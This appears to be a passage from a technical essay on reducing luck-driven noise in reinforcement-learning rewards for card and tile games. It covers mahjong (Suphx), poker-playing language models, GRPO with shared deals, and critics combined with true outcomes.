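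In large games, the program samples cards instead of going through every deal, so luck again affects the values it learns from. Schmid and his colleagues subtract baselines from the sampled values and report that learning is orders of magnitude faster. *Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) describes a way to balance the sampled cards, so that the program doesn't keep drawing some and missing others when it returns to the same point in the game. This method works best in poker games small enough for the program to store every situation separately.

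### Suphx

Regret methods are hard to apply to four-player Japanese mahjong. Each player has up to 13 hidden tiles, players can interrupt the order of play, and an information set contains more than 10⁴⁸ situations on average. *Suphx* (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, 2020) describes a Microsoft Research Asia program that used policy gradients instead.

Suphx has five neural networks, one for choosing a discard and four for special actions. Its developers first trained each network to predict the moves of top human players, using 4 million to 15 million examples per network. The discard network matched the human choice 76.7% of the time. The developers then improved that network by self-play and left the other four unchanged.

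Training a mahjong program requires choosing what to reward. A game on Tenhou, a popular online platform, has 8 to 12 rounds, and the players' total scores decide their final places. If every round gets the reward for the final place, the reward doesn't distinguish well-played rounds from badly played ones. Round scores do, but they can penalize good play, because a player with a big lead may sensibly let somebody in third or fourth place win the last round.

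Their solution was a network that predicts the final reward from the rounds so far. If Φₖ is the prediction after round k, that round's reward is

Φₖ − Φₖ₋₁.

Suppose first place is worth 90 points and, before the last round, the predictor predicts 70 for the leading player. If that player loses a little in the round but stays first, the prediction rises to 90, so the training signal for the round is +20 even though the round's score is negative. In one example from the paper, a version of the program trained on round scores tries to win the last round and risks its lead, while a version trained with the predictor discards the safest tile.

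The predictor had learned from human games, so it could be wrong about a program that plays differently. Even an accurate predictor might not help a program learn. *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026), a study of a Chinese card game, therefore tests separately how well a predictor forecasts match progress and whether training with it produces better players.

Suphx also used hidden information as a training aid. The developers first trained a version that could see the other players' tiles and the tiles still to be drawn. This version became very strong, but an ordinary program couldn't learn well by imitating it, because so many of its choices depended on information the ordinary program didn't have. The developers therefore kept training the strong version while gradually lowering the probability that each hidden feature was visible from 1 to 0, until the program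 saw only what a player sees. It then trained for longer with smaller steps, but learning became unstable unless this last stage was carefully controlled.

To test each idea, Li and colleagues trained three versions on 1.5 million games each and had them play a million games against weaker copies of the human-trained program. Training on round scores improved on imitation, and adding first the predictor and then hidden information each improved play further.

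The final program trained on about 2.5 million games and then played 5,760 on Tenhou. "Stable rank" is the site's measure of long-run strength.

| Player | Games | Stable rank | First place | Last place | Rounds won | Rounds lost by discarding the winner's tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakuuchi (program) | 30,516 | 6.59 | 28.0% | 22.4% | 23.07% | 12.16% |
| NAGA (program) | 9,649 | 6.64 | 25.6% | 21.1% | 22.69% | 11.42% |
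| Top humans, pooled | 8,031 | 7.46 | 28.0% | 20.5% | – | – |
| Suphx | 5,760 | 8.74 | 29.3% | 18.7% | 22.83% | 10.06% |

Suphx won slightly fewer rounds than Bakuuchi but ranked more than two levels higher, because it gave away fewer rounds and seldom finished last. Its advantage over the top humans is about 2.6 standard errors in avoiding last place, but only about 1.7 in finishing first. The human figures come from strong players' occasional games in a room they had mostly left for a higher one, so the figures may not reflect those players' best play.

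Li and colleagues also suggest that winning a round with very good starting tiles should earn less than winning a difficult one, because an easy win is weak evidence of how good the policy is. Subtracting the expected value of the starting tiles would make the reward depend less on luck and still favour the same play.

### A judge that can see the cards

A safer way to use hidden information is to show it to the value function but not to the policy. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) show every player's cards only to the critic, a network that estimates the value of each action during training.

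A critic that sees the hidden cards avoids the strategy fusion of double-dummy analysis in bridge, because it estimates what will happen when players who can't see those cards continue. Its values for a single deal still depend on information the player didn't have, but they average to the correct Q(I, a) over all the deals in the information set.

### Several attempts at the same deal

A critic for a language model can be nearly as large as the model itself. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) explains that Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, avoids the need for a critic by comparing several attempts at the same task. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, often divided by the group's standard deviation.

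In a card game, attempts from different deals aren't directly comparable. An attempt dealt two aces will usually beat the group average however the model plays. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) raises this problem for simpler reinforcement-learning tasks, where differences within a group may reflect the situations each attempt encountered rather than how well the policy handled them. One remedy is to deal every attempt in a group the same cards.

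Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, calculates how much it helps to give the attempts in a group the same luck. If the shared luck explains a fraction λ of the variance in rewards, sharing it multiplies the variance of the difference between two attempts' rewards by 1 − λ. When luck explains 90% of the variance, comparing attempts therefore takes only a tenth as many repetitions. The group's average reward is still a fair baseline for each attempt, provided that the average leaves out that attempt's own reward.

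However, making comparisons between attempts less noisy can make training noisier. In the earlier example of a call against a 40% chance of a bluff, suppose a model calls half the time and makes eight attempts from this point. The opponent's hidden hand accounts for about half of the variance in the model's returns, so using the same hand in all eight attempts halves the variance of the difference in returns between two attempts. But it also makes the variance of the training update 3.6 times as large.

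With a shared deal, all eight attempts face the same hidden hand, so their results favor whichever action was right in hindsight, which is calling if the hand was a bluff and folding if it wasn't. Eight separate deals contain a mixture of bluffs and strong hands, which is closer to what the model needs to learn.

Sharing luck within a group helps most when that luck affects every action about equally, as the player's own cards often do. A developer could therefore keep the model's own cards fixed within a group and redraw the hidden ones. Suphx's developers did something similar in an experiment that retrained the program at the start of each round. They fixed its tiles and simulated 100,000 ways of dealing the rest. The adapted version beat the original 66% of the time, but the retraining was too slow to use online.

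Two experiments support this caution. Sakib trained a small language model to use office software whose tools failed at random. Sharing the failures within a group raised the model's final success rate in all three pairs of runs, by an average of 5.1 percentage points. However, the experiment missed the main target for learning speed that Sakib had set in advance.

*OSCC* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in Leduc hold'em. Across 100,000 comparisons, sharing all the cards cut the variance of the difference between two actions by 56%. Yet in all three training runs, the program that used independent deals ended up less exploitable than the one that shared cards. Three runs are too few to prove that sharing was harmful, but nothing in them suggests that it helped. A program that selected which cards to share by measuring the noise in the updates shared later cards but not the hidden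 starting ones.

### Language models trained on poker

In February 2026, Dai and colleagues introduced ToolPoker, a version of the small model Qwen2.5-7B that can consult a poker solver during play. Training rewards it mainly for choosing the solver's action, with smaller rewards for correct formatting and successful tool use. Dai and colleagues also used rewards based on regret to train a version that plays without a solver.

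They tested each version against three programs trained by reinforcement learning and one that computes near-equilibrium play. Each pairing lasted 100 games. The table shows the average number of chips won per 100 games.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Leduc hold'em | Limit Texas hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| No poker training | −73.0 | −121.6 |
| Trained on regret, no solver during play | −44.8 | −77.7 |
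| ToolPoker | +6.9 | +45.0 |

Burch and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 3.5 chips a game in Leduc hold'em, which gives each average in that column a standard error of about 17 chips. ToolPoker's improvement over the untrained model is therefore clear, but the improvement from regret training alone could be luck. Much of ToolPoker's strength also comes from the solver. The model learned to ask the solver for the right action and repeat it, which is useful but different from learning to find the right action itself.

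Dai and colleagues also compared regret with raw results as the reward, after the same initial training on solver examples. In Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, the model averaged +17.1 chips per 100 games with regret and +10.7 with raw results, a difference that could easily be luck. In Leduc hold'em, their table shows a large advantage for regret, −9.8 against −72.6, but its size is uncertain because their text attributes one of the scores in the table's second row to a different version.

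*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used only true outcomes as the training signal. Its models played noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game against themselves, and received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Since one side may have an advantage, the program used a running average of each role's results in each game as that role's baseline.

The baselines were essential. Without them, one model stopped writing out its reasoning within about 200 training steps, and its score on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12%. The same model kept reasoning and continued to improve when trained with the baselines. Noise in the reward had made training unstable, even though the target was correct.

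After 400 steps, a model trained on all three games beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 53.9% of Kuhn poker games, up from 21.5% before training. In Pig Dice, which it hadn't trained on, its win rate rose from 0.2% to 99.8%. However, an ordinary version of the model that could already follow instructions won 97.6% of its games, so most of that rise probably came from learning to follow the format of a game. The paper is mainly about general reasoning, where the average score of its 4-billion-parameter model on eight tests rose from 34.0% to 44.5%.

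True outcomes are an unbiased training signal only for play against the opponents that produced them, and the choice of opponent affected what the models learned. A model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but Liu and colleagues found that it improved less elsewhere than a model trained by self-play, which they attribute to its exploiting a fixed opponent. *ECHO-2* (2026) found a similar pattern in Texas hold'em. Training a very small Qwen model with GRPO turned an average loss of 1.7 chips against another language model into a gain of 1.2, but the trained model lost to all three rule-based opponents.

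### Rewarding a judge's verdict

Rewarding a learner by a judge's verdict instead of the outcome keeps luck after the decision from affecting the reward, but it trains the learner to do whatever the judge prefers. Rewarding agreement with a solver has the same fault as the matching tests described earlier. With the $50 bet, it favours always calling over equilibrium play, even if the solver picks its action at random in the equilibrium proportions. Always calling then matches the solver in 67% of cases, compared with 56% for equilibrium play.

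Rewards based on regret can also exaggerate the importance of small decisions. Dai and colleagues divide each action's regret by the spread of regrets in that situation. A choice between options that differ in value by a hundredth of a chip can then produce as large a reward as one between options that differ by ten chips.

An imperfect judge adds its own errors to the training signal. In the earlier backgammon example, the judge rated move B 0.04 points above move A, although A was truly better by 0.03. A learner rewarded by this judge will settle on B, and more training will only make it choose B more consistently. Actual game results would eventually favour A, but with a standard deviation of one point per game, it takes about 8,500 replays of each move to establish the difference with 95% confidence.

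The judge may still be the better choice when games are scarce. Its estimate of the difference between the two moves is off by 0.07, and the standard error from outcomes falls below 0.07 only after about 400 replays of each. The judge's estimate is therefore likely to be closer to the truth than an estimate from 50 replays, but not one from 5,000.

A judge's mistakes do more harm in training than in ordinary grading, because the learner searches for whatever scores highest. If ten moves are equally good and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the judge will overrate its top-ranked move by about 0.08 on average. A learner can also steer the game towards positions that the judge overrates. A judge that grades human players well may therefore be unreliable for a program trained on its scores.

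Random grading errors do less harm than consistent ones. If a grader wrongly fails a tenth of all successes at random, every policy's expected reward shrinks by a tenth, so the best policy stays the best. Sakib shows that random errors can still disrupt individual updates. When all eight attempts in a group are correct, there is a 57% chance that such a grader fails at least one but not all of them. If it fails one, the standard calculation gives that attempt an advantage of −2.47 and the other seven +0.35, although all eight did equally well.

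### Combining judges with true outcomes

Developers can use a judge to reduce noise and still let the results decide what is good. Fan and Farina's method does this. Ignoring a setting described below, it estimates the advantage of an action in situation s as

R − V(s) − Σ [Q(s′, a′) − V(s′)],

where the sum runs over everything that happens later. Each bracket is the critic's estimate of how lucky a later choice was, compared with the average over the policy's possible choices. The paper treats cards as nature's choices, so the same correction can cover them.

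Each bracket averages zero whatever the critic's values are, for the same reason that AIVAT's corrections do. A bad critic therefore makes the updates noisier but doesn't change their average. If the judge in the backgammon example were the critic, the learner would still learn to choose A, because the formula still includes the actual results.

Fan and Farina give slightly less weight to events further in the future, using a setting of 0.95 instead of 1. This reduces noise but adds a small bias. A setting of 0 would rely entirely on the critic.

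They tested the method in three ways:

- In three games small enough to measure exploitability exactly, including a version of Liar's Dice, it was more than 15% less exploitable than the four other methods they tried.
- In Dou Dizhu, a three-player Chinese card game, it beat the previous best program by 0.152 points a game, with a standard error of 0.004, over 100,000 duplicate deals.
- In heads-up no-limit hold'em, it beat Slumbot by 3.3 big blinds per 100 hands over a million hands.

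The poker result is the least certain. Its reported margin of error, 1.9, matches the standard error we would expect from the standard deviation of 190 used earlier, so the lead is only about 1.7 standard errors. A luck-adjusted score would have settled the question with far fewer hands.

Suphx's predictor combines the two less completely. The rewards for all the rounds add up to the last prediction minus the first, so the total is right if the last prediction matches the actual final reward. But if the program learns from each round's reward separately, an error in the prediction after round three still makes it reinforce the wrong play in that round. Also counting the later rounds' rewards would cancel that error but would bring back the luck in those rounds.

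Developers could also train directly on luck-adjusted results, without making any judge's opinion the goal. The adjustments leave the policy gradient unchanged on average, as long as the value function is fixed before each game. If the adjustments removed as much noise in training as AIVAT did in the DeepStack match, a program could learn as much from one hand as from about 44 unadjusted hands.
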